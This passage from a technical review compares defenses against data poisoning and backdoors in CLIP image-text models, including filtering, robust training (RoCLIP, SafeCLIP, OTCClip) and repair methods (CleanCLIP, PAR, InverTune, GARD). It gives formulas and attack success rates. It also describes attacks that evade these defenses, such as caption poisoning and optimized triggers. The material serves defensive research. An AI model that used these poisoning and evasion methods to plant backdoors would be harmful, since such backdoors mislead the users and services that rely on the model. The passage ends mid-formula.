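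The comparison is not quite fair to RoCLIP, which trained for 24 passes while the other models trained for 48. It may also favor SafeCLIP over the CLIP baseline, because SafeCLIP uses random alterations, which raised accuracy considerably in the RoCLIP experiment, and the baseline apparently does not. SafeCLIP could therefore be less accurate than an equally well-trained ordinary model without the table showing it.

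RoCLIP did much worse in an independent test than in its original evaluation. When Li and colleagues used it as a baseline for TraceGuard, it lowered the attack metric by 20.76 points against the MM-Poison attack, but performance on the clean task fell by 58.99 points. Filtering with TraceGuard lowered the attack metric by 19.81 points and clean performance by 0.49. RoCLIP's clean-task loss was several times what the RoCLIP paper reported, so the training may have failed on that dataset. RoCLIP needs a pool that contains a suitable caption for every image and encoders good enough to find it, and neither is certain early in training.

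### What the extra training costs

RoCLIP adds about 6% to the time of each pass, mostly for the random alterations. Yang and colleagues estimate that SafeCLIP with five warm-up passes adds 29.84% to total training time. The density-based detector of Huang and colleagues adds far more because it requires a second full training run.

Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025) later measured a much higher overhead in *Pre-training CLIP against Data Poisoning with Optimal Transport-based Matching and Alignment*. One pass took 4 hours 11 minutes with SafeCLIP and 1 hour 23 minutes with RoCLIP. They attribute the difference to the risky pairs, which SafeCLIP processes both in their original form and as altered copies. This would nearly double the data, but SafeCLIP took about three times as long, so part of the gap may come from the implementation. Trainers should measure the overhead on their own systems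 before relying on the 30% figure.

### Matching parts of the picture with words

RoCLIP compares one embedding of the whole image with one of the whole caption, which can hide mismatches in the details. OTCClip, a successor by Zhang and colleagues, compares image patches with individual words.

It does this with optimal transport, a method for finding the cheapest way to move goods from a set of sources to a set of destinations. Here the sources are the patches and the destinations are the words. The cost $C_{uv}$ of moving a unit from patch $u$ to word $v$ is one minus their similarity. The plan $T_{uv}$ fixes how much goes from each patch to each word, under the condition that every patch sends out its full share and every word receives its own. The distance between picture and caption is the cost of the best plan:

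$$\min_{T}\sum_{u,v} T_{uv}\,C_{uv}$$

For example, a spaniel photo might have one patch showing the dog and one showing a sofa, each with half of the weight. With the caption "spaniel, sofa", suppose the transport cost is 0.2 between a patch and its matching word and 0.8 between a patch and the other word. The best plan sends each patch to its matching word, for a total cost of 0.2. If every combination with the words "ripe banana" costs 0.9, every plan costs 0.9, and the photo will not be paired with that caption. OTCClip also adds a term that makes the plan faster to compute, and two further losses that align patches with words and preserve relations within each picture and each caption.

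Zhang and colleagues tested the methods with far more poison than the earlier studies did. Their stated test setting for targeted poisoning is 0.5%, although their main text gives two different rates. For backdoors, they used 5% on COCO and 0.5% on a million pairs from Conceptual Captions.

| Attack and dataset | No defense | RoCLIP | SafeCLIP | OTCClip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted poisoning, Conceptual Captions | 93.75% | 56.25% | 6.25% | 0% |
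| Targeted poisoning, COCO | 68.75% | 43.75% | 25% | 6.25% |
| Blend, Conceptual Captions | 99.3% | 23.71% | 5.47% | 0.3% |
| Blend, COCO | 92.5% | 43.6% | 36.67% | 0% |
| WaNet, Conceptual Captions | 97.42% | 26.27% | 3.43% | 0% |

OTCClip clearly resists heavy poisoning better in these runs, but its reported gain in accuracy is less certain. Zhang and colleagues report an average zero-shot accuracy over ten datasets of 13.1% for OTCClip, 10.4% for ordinary CLIP and 9.3% for RoCLIP. But the CLIP and RoCLIP rows are identical to those in the original RoCLIP paper, where the poison rate was much lower and RoCLIP matched captions every third pass instead of every second. The attack success rates and accuracies therefore probably come from different RoCLIP models. OTCClip also takes about 50% longer per pass than RoCLIP.

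### Asking a language model what should be in the picture

Ishmam and Thomas, in *Semantic Shield*, bring in knowledge from outside the dataset. Before training, a language model called Vicuna lists 25 visible features that a caption implies, and the trainer keeps the five that best fit the picture. For a boat these could include sails, a propeller and water. Training then adds three things to the contrastive loss:

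- It teaches the model to align patches of the picture with the listed features.
- It penalizes the image encoder for paying attention to patches that match none of them.
- It gives a pair less weight in the contrastive loss if its picture matches the features badly overall.

If a photo of a bus has a checkerboard patch and the caption "a ripe banana", the list might include a yellow peel and a curved shape. The checkerboard resembles neither, so the encoder learns to ignore it. The bus doesn't match them either, so the whole pair counts for less.

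Ishmam and Thomas tested Semantic Shield on COCO and on Flickr30k, another set of captioned photographs, poisoning 0.01% of the data for the backdoor attacks. They measured Hit@1, the share of attacked queries for which the top search result is the one the attacker wanted. On COCO, Semantic Shield cut Hit@1 from 90.66% to 0.9% for a patch backdoor and from 100% to 0% for two nearly invisible triggers. Retrieval on clean data stayed close to normal in most tests, though on Flickr30k it fell from 68.14% to 62.12% in one poisoning experiment.

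These results are hard to compare with those of SafeCLIP, because Ishmam and Thomas tested neither SafeCLIP nor RoCLIP. They also started from an image encoder already trained on ImageNet, which gave it an advantage over the other methods because it could recognize common objects before it saw any poisoned pairs. The language model has to process every caption in the dataset, which takes a lot of compute for hundreds of millions of pairs. Ishmam and Thomas expect the method to work less well on charts and abstract text, and warn that an attacker could target the language model through the captions.

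### More poison, and more data

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that SafeCLIP is weak when the poison rate is high. They write that at 0.5% the warm-up no longer separated most planted pairs from clean ones. They suggest that a small, trusted set of pairs would help, but they don't test it. Their own results are less severe than this warning suggests. A patch backdoor at 0.5% still failed completely on COCO, and targeted poisoning at 0.1% on a million pairs succeeded for one picture in 16. The higher attack success rates in the table from Zhang and colleagues fit the warning better.

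This is not the most pressing objection for web-scale pre-training, because poisoning 0.5% of a 400-million-pair dataset would take two million poisoned pairs, about ten times as many as an attacker could control for $1,000. A much smaller dataset, such as one for fine-tuning, could easily contain 0.5% poison.

The small scale of the experiments is a bigger concern, since none of those above used more than about 3 million pairs. Bansal and colleagues' model reached 19% zero-shot accuracy with that much data. A defense that doesn't lower accuracy at that level might still lower it in a stronger model, such as OpenAI's ResNet-50 CLIP, which reaches 59.6%.

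Yang and colleagues examined how SafeCLIP's first safe set changes with dataset size at a poison rate of 0.05%. The last column is calculated from their figures.

| Pairs in the dataset | Planted pairs | Share of data in the first safe set | Planted pairs in the first safe set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 50 | 6.25% | 0.1 |
| 1 million | 500 | 11.38% | 0.4 |
| 3 million | 1,500 | 17.79% | 3.2 |

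The SafeCLIP paper takes the low poison rates in these safe sets as a sign that the method will protect large datasets. But the number of planted pairs that get through rises with dataset size, and Carlini and Terzis found that the number may matter more than the share. If the proportion from the last row held for 400 million pairs, over 400 planted pairs would enter the first safe set. Later rankings might remove them, so this is a reason to test SafeCLIP on more data rather than evidence that it fails.

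SafeCLIP's schedule is another obstacle because it needs many passes over the data to enlarge the safe set. If a run had only ten passes, the warm-up would take six, and the CLIP loss would cover little more than a fifth of the data by the end. A trainer could enlarge the set faster, but Yang and colleagues warn that this raises the risk of admitting poisoned pairs.

### Captions that look at home

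Most of these tests used attacks that were not designed to evade the defense, but Yang and colleagues did try some adaptive ones. Against SafeCLIP, they planted patched pictures with correct captions to try to poison the image encoder during the passes that use no captions. The attack never succeeded at rates of up to 0.15%. Zhang and colleagues optimized a trigger against OTCClip's matching score and also report a 0% success rate.

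Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) posed a stronger challenge in *ToxicTextCLIP*, where they poisoned the captions instead of the pictures. Their attacker can plant between 1 and 10,000 pairs and doesn't know the victim's architecture or training procedure. They report success rates of up to 95.83% for targeted poisoning and a Hit@1 of up to 98.68% for a backdoor triggered by a word or sentence in the text.

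On Conceptual Captions, targeted poisoning still succeeded 70.83% of the time against RoCLIP, and the backdoor reached a Hit@1 of 91.15%. CleanCLIP, which repairs a model after training, did about as badly, with 75% for targeted poisoning and 86.63% for the backdoor. Yao and colleagues state that their attack also gets past SafeCLIP. Both targeted poisoning figures are multiples of 1/24, which suggests that the test used 24 target pictures. In that case, the gap between RoCLIP and CleanCLIP on targeted poisoning would be one picture.

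According to the RoCLIP paper, false links form slowly because planted captions are far from the other captions in the attacker's chosen class. This assumption fails for ToxicTextCLIP, whose captions lie close to the centre of that class, so the genuine captions around them can reinforce the false link instead of resisting it. The text backdoor breaks a second assumption, that the trigger is in the image, which is where all of RoCLIP's and SafeCLIP's backdoor tests put it. RoCLIP also adds every caption to its pool, including the planted ones.

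The picture and the caption still don't match, however, so a plain CLIP-score threshold caught most of these pairs in the TraceGuard comparison. RoCLIP and SafeCLIP have to assess the pairs with a model that is still learning from them. A trainer could apply the threshold first and then use SafeCLIP on the remaining pairs. This combination would be worth testing because removing most of these poisons did not stop the attack when ordinary training followed.

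## Repairing a poisoned CLIP model: CleanCLIP and its limits

Filtering and robust training can't repair a finished CLIP model unless a laboratory trains it again from scratch. Fine-tuning takes less computation, because it trains the existing model a little further on a small set of pairs that the defender trusts. Bansal and colleagues proposed CleanCLIP to repair models this way. They trained their original models for 64 passes over 3 million pairs, then fine-tuned them for ten passes over 100,000, about 190 times fewer pairs in total. One person could check the trusted set by eye in about 28 hours, at one second per pair.

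### A loss that never compares pictures with captions

The simplest repair would be to continue ordinary CLIP training on the trusted pairs. Bansal and colleagues tried this on a model with a patch backdoor, and the ASR fell only from 99.94% to 99.8%. The trusted pairs came from the model's own training set, so it probably matched them well already, leaving the contrastive loss little to correct. None of the pairs contained the patch, so the loss did not penalize the link between the patch and bananas.

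That link connects something in pictures with something in captions. CleanCLIP tries to weaken it with a second loss that, like SafeCLIP's warm-up, trains each encoder on its own medium, by matching every picture and every caption with an altered copy of itself. Let $x_i$ and $y_i$ be the embeddings of picture $i$ and caption $i$ in a batch of $N$ pairs, and $\tilde{x}_i$ and $\tilde{y}_i$ those of their altered copies. The self-supervised loss is

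$$L_{SS} = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{\langle x_i,\tilde{x}_i\rangle/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{\langle x_i,\tilde{x}_j\rangle/\tau}} + \log\frac{e^{\langle y_i,\tilde{y}_i\rangle/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{\langle y_i,\tilde{y}_j\rangle/\tau}}\right]$$

and the whole repair minimizes

$$L_{\mathrm{CleanCLIP}} = \lambda_1 L + \lambda_2 L_{SS}$$

where $L$ is CLIP's usual contrastive loss. By default, both weights are 1.

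For a photo of a bus, the first fraction is the probability that the image encoder matches the photo to its own altered copy, out of the altered copies of all the pictures in the batch. To do this well, the encoder must represent what the picture shows, regardless of its caption.

Bansal and colleagues checked the effect on 500 ImageNet pictures, each with and without the faint overlay of the Blend attack. In a model trained on clean data, the embeddings of the two versions had an average cosine similarity of 0.8 (converted here from their distance measure). In the poisoned model it was 0.19, because the overlay outweighed almost everything else in the picture. CleanCLIP raised it to 0.72.

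The repair is indirect, though. The trusted set contains no triggers, so neither loss trains the model to ignore them. The backdoor fades only if the self-supervised loss happens to change the encoders in a way that disrupts it.

### The original results

Bansal and colleagues trained CLIP models with a ResNet-50 image encoder on Conceptual Captions, with 1,500 poisoned pairs (0.05%) in each model's training data and "banana" as the target. They repaired each model with both losses together and with each loss alone. Each cell below gives the ASR, then clean accuracy.

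| Attack | No repair | Contrastive loss only | Self-supervised loss only | CleanCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 99.94% / 19.06% | 99.8% / 18.49% | 0.9% / 13.05% | 10.46% / 18.10% |
| Blend | 99.45% / 18.33% | 99.0% / 17.83% | 0.5% / 11.09% | 9.8% / 18.14% |
| WaNet | 99.17% / 18.83% | 98.0% / 17.87% | 0.02% / 12.79% | 0.1% / 18.69% |
| Clean-label patch | 83.58% / 19.33% | 70.12% / 18.43% | 0.9% / 13.43% | 11.08% / 18.99% |

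The self-supervised loss removes the backdoor but also damages the match between pictures and captions that zero-shot classification needs. The contrastive loss preserves that match. Using both lowers accuracy by less than a point, but for three of the four attacks, the model still classified about one in ten triggered pictures as a banana. That is a large improvement, though an attacker who can try a dozen pictures would probably still succeed. The tested triggers also make the method look more effective than it is. *Perturb and Recover* (2024) reports that existing cleaning techniques fail against simple structured patterns.

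When Bansal and colleagues raised the self-supervised weight $\lambda_2$ from 0.5 to 8, Blend's ASR fell steadily and accuracy hardly changed. The size of the trusted set mattered more for the patch, whose ASR after repair was 53% with 10,000 pairs, 50.32% with 50,000 and 10.46% with 100,000.

The results also depended on the source of the trusted pairs. Someone repairing a downloaded model may not have any of its original training data, so Bansal and colleagues also tried 100,000 pairs from COCO and from SBU Captions, another captioned image set. Average accuracy fell from 18.9% to 15.1% with either. The patch's ASR fell to 2.5% with SBU Captions, but only to 29.31% with COCO.

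These models are weak, so Bansal and colleagues also poisoned OpenAI's ResNet-50 CLIP by fine-tuning it on 500,000 pairs, 1,500 of them with the patch. This raised the ASR to 94.6% and left accuracy at 58.4%. CleanCLIP, using 250,000 trusted pairs, lowered the ASR to 17% and accuracy to 57%.

### Fine-tuning the image encoder on labels

A simpler repair worked better for users who only need CLIP to classify images into a fixed list of classes. Bansal and colleagues fine-tuned the image encoder of each poisoned model with supervised learning on 50,000 labelled ImageNet photos, 50 per class. The ASR dropped to 0% for the patch, Blend and WaNet, and to 0.17% for the clean-label patch. Accuracy was between 40% and 42%, but this is not comparable with the original model's 19% because that model had never seen labelled examples of the test classes. With only 5,000 photos, the patch's ASR was still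 0%, but accuracy was 12.43%.

After this training, the similarity between a picture and its triggered version was about 0.65, lower than after CleanCLIP. The encoder therefore still reacted to the overlay, even though the classifier no longer labelled such pictures as bananas. Anyone who reuses that encoder for another task should retest it.

### Models that CleanCLIP cannot repair

Some developers add self-supervised losses to CLIP's training from the start because this makes the models more accurate. In *Effective Backdoor Mitigation in Vision-Language Models Depends on the Pre-training Objective*, Verma, Bhatt and colleagues (2023) asked whether CleanCLIP still works on models trained this way.

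They trained some models with the contrastive loss alone and others with the contrastive and self-supervised losses together. The training sets had 3 million pairs (Conceptual Captions) or 6 million (half of Conceptual 12M), and 0.05% of the pairs had a patch on the image and a banana caption. They compared versions of the two kinds of model that had similar accuracy. They also poisoned OpenAI's CLIP by fine-tuning it under each objective.

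Verma and colleagues then ran CleanCLIP for 20 passes over 100,000 clean pairs, trying up to 85 learning rates on a single model. They counted a repair as successful only if the ASR was 5% or less. Most of the original CleanCLIP results in the table above would not meet this standard. The last column below gives the highest accuracy among the repaired versions that did. Figures marked "about" are calculated from the relative changes Verma and colleagues report.

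| Poisoned model | Training losses | ASR before | Accuracy before | Accuracy after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 million pairs, patch | contrastive | 99.88% | 16.00% | 16.49% |
| 3 million pairs, patch | both | 99.03% | 17.04% | 14.16% |
| 6 million pairs, patch | contrastive | 99.98% | 23.76% | 24.04% |
| 6 million pairs, patch | both | 99.45% | 23.86% | 13.05% |
| 6 million pairs, clean-label patch | contrastive | 88.27% | 22.96% | about 25% |
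| 6 million pairs, clean-label patch | both | 88.01% | 23.09% | about 19% |
| OpenAI's CLIP, patch | contrastive | 99.20% | 60.30% | about 50% |
| OpenAI's CLIP, patch | both | 90.24% | 59.81% | about 40% |

The models trained with both losses became less accurate in every setting, losing 45% of their accuracy in the worst case. A larger trusted set, up to 100 passes and a higher weight on the self-supervised loss improved the trade-off slightly but never successfully repaired a model.

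Verma and colleagues advise developers to train with the contrastive loss alone, so that they can clean their models later. But in their own experiments, cleaning still substantially reduced the accuracy of some models trained this way. OpenAI's CLIP lost about a sixth of its accuracy even when they had poisoned it using only the contrastive loss. With a Vision Transformer as the image encoder, the contrastive model lost 30% of its accuracy and the model trained with both losses lost 41%. Cleaning left accuracy nearly unchanged only for a ResNet-50 trained from scratch on a few million pairs.

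Bansal and colleagues reached a 17% ASR on OpenAI's CLIP while losing little accuracy. Judging by the losses above, they could probably have pushed the ASR lower, but would have lost more accuracy.

### Why the extra losses might matter

Verma and colleagues believe that training with both losses implants the backdoor more strongly. They also tested another explanation, that CleanCLIP works only if it uses a loss the model has not trained on before. They tried to repair the 6-million-pair model by adding a third loss, deep clustering, which sorts the trusted pictures into 1,000 groups and trains the image encoder to predict each picture's group. The repair failed, even when the groups came from SigLIP, a much stronger model. A heavy penalty on large weights also failed, as did shrinking all the weights and adding noise before fine-tuning.

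These experiments show that the backdoor is hard to remove, but not why. Verma and colleagues measure a backdoor's strength only by how hard it is to remove. The usual measure, the ASR before repair, was slightly lower with both losses in all four pairs of rows in the table, so it gives no sign of a stronger backdoor. The failure of the clustering test is also weak evidence against the rival explanation, because the test kept the two old losses and added one new one, and a different new loss might have worked.

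The models also differed in batch size, which was 256 pairs for those trained with the contrastive loss and 128 for the others. Verma and colleagues used the contrastive models from their most accurate point in training, and the others from whichever point matched that accuracy. Neither difference obviously caused the result, but a fair test of the explanation would remove both.

Another possible mechanism is that self-supervised training may teach the encoder to recognize the patch despite crops and colour changes, because the altered copy of a patched picture usually contains the patch too. CleanCLIP uses the same kind of alterations, which would then do little to disturb this recognition. A repair using alterations that the model had never trained on would test this idea.

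The effect is better supported than any explanation of its cause. Verma and colleagues found it in all five settings they tested, which varied the amount of data, the image encoder, the choice of patched images and the method of inserting the poison. However, they compared only two training objectives, so the broader claim that "stronger" training makes repair harder goes beyond their evidence. The paired models had nearly equal accuracy, so accuracy alone cannot explain why one was harder to repair.

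### Repairing a model that someone else trained

Someone repairing a downloaded checkpoint cannot choose the objective it was trained with. They can look for it in the model's documentation, but an attacker who trained the model could have used both losses without reducing its accuracy, and could have lied about it there.

A repairer who doesn't know the trigger cannot measure the ASR, so she has to decide when to stop fine-tuning without knowing whether the backdoor is gone. Verma and colleagues found that this matters little for models trained with the contrastive loss alone. In three repair runs with different learning rates, these models moved smoothly towards high accuracy and a low ASR, and the last version was a good choice. For models trained with both losses, the best version came somewhere in the middle, and further fine-tuning could lower accuracy and raise the ASR again. The accuracies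 in the table are all for the best version, chosen with knowledge of the trigger, so a repairer without that knowledge should expect worse results.

One partial remedy would be to plant a harmless test backdoor in a copy of the model and choose the cleaning settings that remove it. That would be better than guessing, but the unknown backdoor may be harder to remove than the test one.

The trusted set has to be almost perfectly clean. When Verma and colleagues left five poisoned pairs among the 100,000, the contrastive models kept an ASR of 30% to 50% at full accuracy. The 6-million-pair model trained with both losses reached an ASR below 5% only after losing about 80% of its accuracy, and no repaired version of the 3-million-pair model had an ASR below 90%.

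Trusted pairs may not be clean even if they come from a reputable dataset. Bansal and colleagues assumed that their copy of Conceptual Captions was clean, but the dataset includes the 798 birthday cake pictures that Huang and colleagues linked to a backdoor. A random sample of 100,000 of its 3 million pairs would contain about 27 of these pictures, and fine-tuning on that sample would probably leave the cake backdoor in place.

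### TA-Cleaner: adding false captions

*CleanerCLIP* (Xun, Liang and colleagues, 2024) refines CleanCLIP with a method also called TA-Cleaner, which adds a third loss to CleanCLIP's two. In each pass over the trusted data, the method picks a few thousand captions at random and creates two short variants of each. The positive variant keeps the main subject, verb and object, so "a brown dog sleeping on an old sofa" might become "dog sleeping on sofa". The negative variant replaces the adjectives, the verb or the nouns, giving something like "dog jumping over sofa". The added loss pulls the picture towards the positive variant and away from the negative ones. This is meant to weaken triggers tied to a caption's meaning by making the model attend to every part of the caption.

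Xun and colleagues tested this on OpenAI's ResNet-50 CLIP after fine-tuning it on 500,000 pairs, 1,500 of them poisoned. The SSBA attack gives each picture its own faint pattern. The figures are attack success rates.

| Attack | No repair | CleanCLIP | TA-Cleaner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 91.28% | 1.88% | 0.45% |
| Blend | 68.7% | 13.29% | 12.84% |
| SIG | 80.08% | 10.06% | 1.41% |
| WaNet | 91.83% | 0.53% | 0.15% |
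| SSBA | 50.08% | 3.87% | 1.06% |
| BadCLIP | 99.27% | 69.87% | 17.85% |

The largest gain is against BadCLIP, in which the attacker optimizes the trigger to resemble real pictures of the target. Both repairs lowered accuracy from about 59% to between 51% and 55%, a much bigger loss than Bansal and colleagues saw on the same OpenAI model.

Some of TA-Cleaner's advantage may come from the settings. Xun and colleagues fine-tuned with a learning rate about eleven times as high as for CleanCLIP, and they used 3,000 captions per pass against BadCLIP but 1,000 against the other attacks. A repairer who doesn't know the attack could not adjust the number of captions to it, though she could always use 3,000. Xun and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test triggers in the text. They also started from a model that OpenAI had trained with the contrastive loss alone, so their results do not show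 whether the extra captions would help with the models that CleanCLIP failed to repair.

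## Later repair methods: PAR, InverTune and GARD

CleanCLIP trains the image encoder to match each picture with a randomly altered copy, so its success may depend on the alterations it uses. Singh, Croce and Hein examined this in *Perturb and Recover* (preprint 2024, CVPR Findings 2026). CleanCLIP and RoCLIP both alter pictures with AutoAugment, a standard collection of strong distortions. Researchers often test repairs with triggers made of random noise. Singh and colleagues suspect that AutoAugment includes similar noise, so an encoder that learns to ignore the distortions also learns to ignore the trigger. If so, a trigger unlike any of the distortions would survive the repair.

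### Stripes, triangles and a watermark

Perturb and Recover, the paper that introduced PAR, tested this by replacing the noise with coloured stripes, faint triangles or the word "Watermarked". The test model was OpenAI's ResNet-50 CLIP, backdoored by fine-tuning on 400,000 pairs, 2,000 of them poisoned. The paper then tried to repair it with CleanCLIP and PAR, using 250,000 clean pairs. The figures are attack success rates.

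| Trigger | No repair | RoCLIP | CleanCLIP | PAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise patch | 99.2% | 75.1% | 14.5% | 6.3% |
| Striped patch | 99.8% | 82.0% | 62.3% | 42.4% |
| Noise overlay | 99.4% | 1.5% | 19.5% | 0.0% |
| Striped overlay | 95.6% | 7.0% | 61.8% | 0.1% |
| Triangles | 85.7% | 37.1% | 48.7% | 10.3% |
| Watermark text | 95.6% | 59.1% | 42.4% | 18.1% |
| WaNet | 99.2% | 2.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
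| BadCLIP | 98.8% | not tested | 40.1% | 30.4% |

CleanCLIP removes much less of the backdoor when the trigger has a regular structure. The case against RoCLIP is weaker. It also failed on the noise patch, and it removed most of the backdoor that used the striped overlay, so structure alone doesn't explain its failures. RoCLIP is also designed for training from scratch, so Singh and colleagues had to adapt it to fine-tune a finished model on poisoned data.

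Two further experiments support their explanation for CleanCLIP. Adding stripes to its alterations lowered the striped overlay's ASR from 61.8% to 0.1%, but the watermark's only from 42.4% to 34.6%, so a defender would have to guess the pattern in advance. Raising the weight of the self-supervised loss, to as much as 1,000, hardly changed the ASR of the striped patch. Raising the learning rate by half lowered it from 62.3% to 16.8%, but accuracy also fell, from 53.0% to 49.8%. Singh and colleagues conclude that CleanCLIP cleans such a model only by moving its weights far from where they started.

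### PAR: pushing the encoders away from their old state

PAR, short for Perturb and Recover, makes that movement its explicit goal. The repairer keeps a frozen copy of the poisoned model. Let $\phi(x_i)$ be the embedding of trusted picture $i$ in the model under repair and $\phi_P(x_i)$ its embedding in the frozen copy. For a batch of $N$ pairs, the image encoder has moved by

$$S_\phi = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert \phi(x_i)-\phi_P(x_i)\rVert^2 = 2-\frac{2}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\cos\big(\phi(x_i),\phi_P(x_i)\big)$$

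and $S_\psi$ is the same quantity for the captions. PAR minimizes

$$L_{\mathrm{PAR}} = L - \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\mathbb{1}[S_\phi\le\tau]\,S_\phi+\mathbb{1}[S_\psi\le\tau]\,S_\psi\Big)$$

where $L$ is CLIP's contrastive loss. The symbol $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the condition in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise, so training rewards distance only until it exceeds the threshold $\tau$. After that, the contrastive loss restores the model's ordinary performance.

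Singh and colleagues set $\tau$ to 2.15. The average cosine between old and new embeddings then has to fall to (2 − 2.15)/2 = −0.075, which corresponds to an angle slightly larger than a right angle. Classification can still work because it depends only on the positions of image and caption embeddings relative to each other. But anyone who has stored embeddings from the old model would have to recompute them.

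The objective doesn't guarantee that the backdoor disappears. If both encoders reversed the direction of every embedding, the contrastive loss would stay the same, the distance would reach its maximum of 4, and a triggered picture would still match the banana caption. PAR relies on training not finding such a solution. Singh and colleagues call it an assumption that moving the embeddings far enough destroys the false link, and the 42.4% that remains for the striped patch suggests that this sometimes fails.

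PAR and CleanCLIP both reduced accuracy from about 57.5% to about 53%, while RoCLIP reduced it to about 48%. PAR also lowered the accuracy of a clean ResNet-50 CLIP from 59.6% to 54.3%, so repairing a model without knowing whether it has a backdoor may reduce its accuracy for no benefit.

With a Vision Transformer (ViT-B/32) as the image encoder, PAR lowered the ASR of the triangle trigger to 15.9%, compared with 91.4% for CleanCLIP. But when Singh and colleagues used the same repaired model to find captions for pictures with the triangles, the attacker's target still appeared in the top five results 91.5% of the time. A low ASR in classification is therefore poor evidence that a model is safe for search.

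### Repair with synthetic pairs

Collecting 250,000 pairs that are certainly clean is expensive, so Singh and colleagues also tried pairs with images generated by a text-to-image model. These are their results for PAR on the Vision Transformer, which had an accuracy between 59% and 60% before repair.

| Trigger | Trusted pairs | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Striped patch | 250,000 real | 54.4% | 50.1% |
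| Striped patch | 250,000 synthetic | 50.0% | 15.9% |
| Striped patch | 500,000 synthetic | 48.0% | 3.7% |
| Watermark text | 250,000 real | 56.1% | 37.3% |
| Watermark text | 250,000 synthetic | 49.5% | 5.9% |
| Watermark text | 500,000 synthetic | 49.3% | 5.2% |

The paper calls synthetic data a cheap and effective replacement for real data. Synthetic data does remove the backdoor, but the loss of ten to twelve points of accuracy is large. Raising $\tau$ also lowers ASR at the expense of accuracy, so some of the apparent advantage of synthetic pairs may come from the same tradeoff. Caption retrieval on COCO did not get worse, perhaps because the synthetic captions describe their images better than web captions do.

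### InverTune: finding the hidden target first

PAR treats every model the same way, whatever its backdoor does. Sun, Li and colleagues, in *InverTune*, presented at the NDSS security symposium in February 2026, first try to find out which class the attacker chose. Their method has three steps:

1. The repairer searches for a universal adversarial perturbation, a single change that makes the model misclassify nearly any picture. She adds it to many pictures and looks for the class whose share of the predictions rises most.
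2. She reconstructs a trigger for that class by trigger inversion, as Huang and colleagues did for the birthday cake caption. An extra term in the loss keeps pictures with the trigger close to the originals.
3. She compares the model's internal activations on pictures with and without this trigger, and fine-tunes only the neurons that react to it.

The first step works because a backdoor creates an easy route to one class, and a search for any route to a wrong answer tends to find it. If $P_{adv}(y)$ and $P_{clean}(y)$ are the shares of pictures that the model assigns to class $y$ with and without the perturbation, the suspected target is

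$$y_t = \arg\max_y\,\big[P_{adv}(y)-P_{clean}(y)\big]$$

In a BadCLIP model that targeted "mushroom", the perturbation raised the number of test pictures classified as mushrooms from 6 to 48,623 out of 50,000. The increase was much smaller for BadEncoder, which attacks only the image encoder, with the count rising from 422 to 2,522, but mushroom was still the class that gained most.

The third step minimizes

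$$\sum_{i}\big(a_i^{clean}-a_i^{trig}\big)^2+\beta\,\big(s-s^{orig}\big)^2$$

where $a_i$ is the activation of a selected neuron, $s$ is the similarity of a clean picture and its text, and $s^{orig}$ is that similarity before the repair. The first term makes the neurons respond alike with and without the reconstructed trigger, and the second preserves the model's ordinary behaviour. This takes 200 training steps on one batch of 64 clean examples, though the whole method uses 50,000 ImageNet photos.

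Sun and colleagues tested six attacks on a ResNet-50 and report an ASR of at most 1.02% after repair, with accuracy between 53.5% and 56.1%. The repair depends heavily on the class identified in the first step. When they deliberately gave the later steps the second-ranked class, "agaric" (a mushroom), the ASR was still only 0.97%, but it was 49.38% with the third-ranked class, a swimsuit, and 78.88% with "bee", chosen at random.

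InverTune takes its candidate targets from the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Sun and colleagues argue that a target outside this list will usually have a close relative in it, such as agaric for mushroom. This is plausible for animals and household objects but doubtful for a brand or a person's name. In *Robust Defense Strategies for Multimodal Contrastive Learning*, Hossain, Sajeeda and colleagues (2025) instead find suspicious regions and affected labels by comparing the poisoned model's output with that of an image-segmentation model.

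In *GARD*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) designed an attack for which InverTune picks the wrong class. They replaced BadCLIP's patch with an optimized whole-image pattern and kept "banana" as the target. InverTune identified "screen", and the ASR fell only from 93.77% to 72.62%. When they supplied the right class, the ASR fell to 3.45%. They attribute the error to InverTune's first step, which used a local patch as its perturbation in their tests. This can't be the full explanation, because Sun and colleagues found the right class for Blend, SIG and WaNet, which also use whole-image triggers. The problem may be specific to optimized whole-image triggers.

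### GARD: repair without a target or a trigger

GARD, by Wang and colleagues, looks for small changes to an image that move its embedding as far as possible, then trains the encoder to undo the movement. It does not search for a target or reconstruct a trigger.

In a preliminary experiment, Wang and colleagues tested whether such changes reveal a backdoor. They used two poisoned ViT-B/32 encoders, both with "mushroom" as the target. One had a BadCLIP backdoor, triggered by a small patch in the corner, and the other had a BadVision backdoor, triggered by a faint pattern over the whole image. For each of 256 images, they optimized a faint change to the whole image and, separately, a patch in the centre, without using the target or the real trigger.

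| Backdoor | Perturbation | Rise in probability of "mushroom" (points) | Rank of "mushroom" among 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadVision (whole image) | whole image | 30.61 | 1st |
| BadVision (whole image) | patch | 0.03 | 218th |
| BadCLIP (patch) | patch | 3.43 | 1st |
| BadCLIP (patch) | whole image | 0.11 | 147th |

The ranks come from the rise in each class's average probability. The search patch was four times the area of BadCLIP's real patch and in a different place, so the two patches need not match exactly. A rise of 3.43 points is small, though, and the experiment covers only one encoder of each kind.

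GARD therefore uses both perturbations. Let $f(x)$ be the embedding of picture $x$, scaled to length 1. The whole-image perturbation is

$$\delta^{*}=\arg\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon}\big[1-\cos\big(f(x+\delta),f(x)\big)\big]$$

where the condition under the maximum limits the change in each colour value to $\epsilon$, here 8 on a scale of 255. The patch is

$$p^{*}=\arg\max_{p}\big[1-\cos\big(f(\mathcal{P}(x,p,\ell)),f(x)\big)\big]$$

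where $\mathcal{P}(x,p,\ell)$ is the picture with patch $p$ pasted at position $\ell$. GARD approximates each maximum with six optimization steps. It then fine-tunes the model on

$$L_{\mathrm{GARD}}=L+0.8\,L_g+0.8\,L_p,\qquad L_q=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[1-\cos\big(f(x_i^{q}),\mathrm{sg}[f(x_i)]\big)\Big]$$

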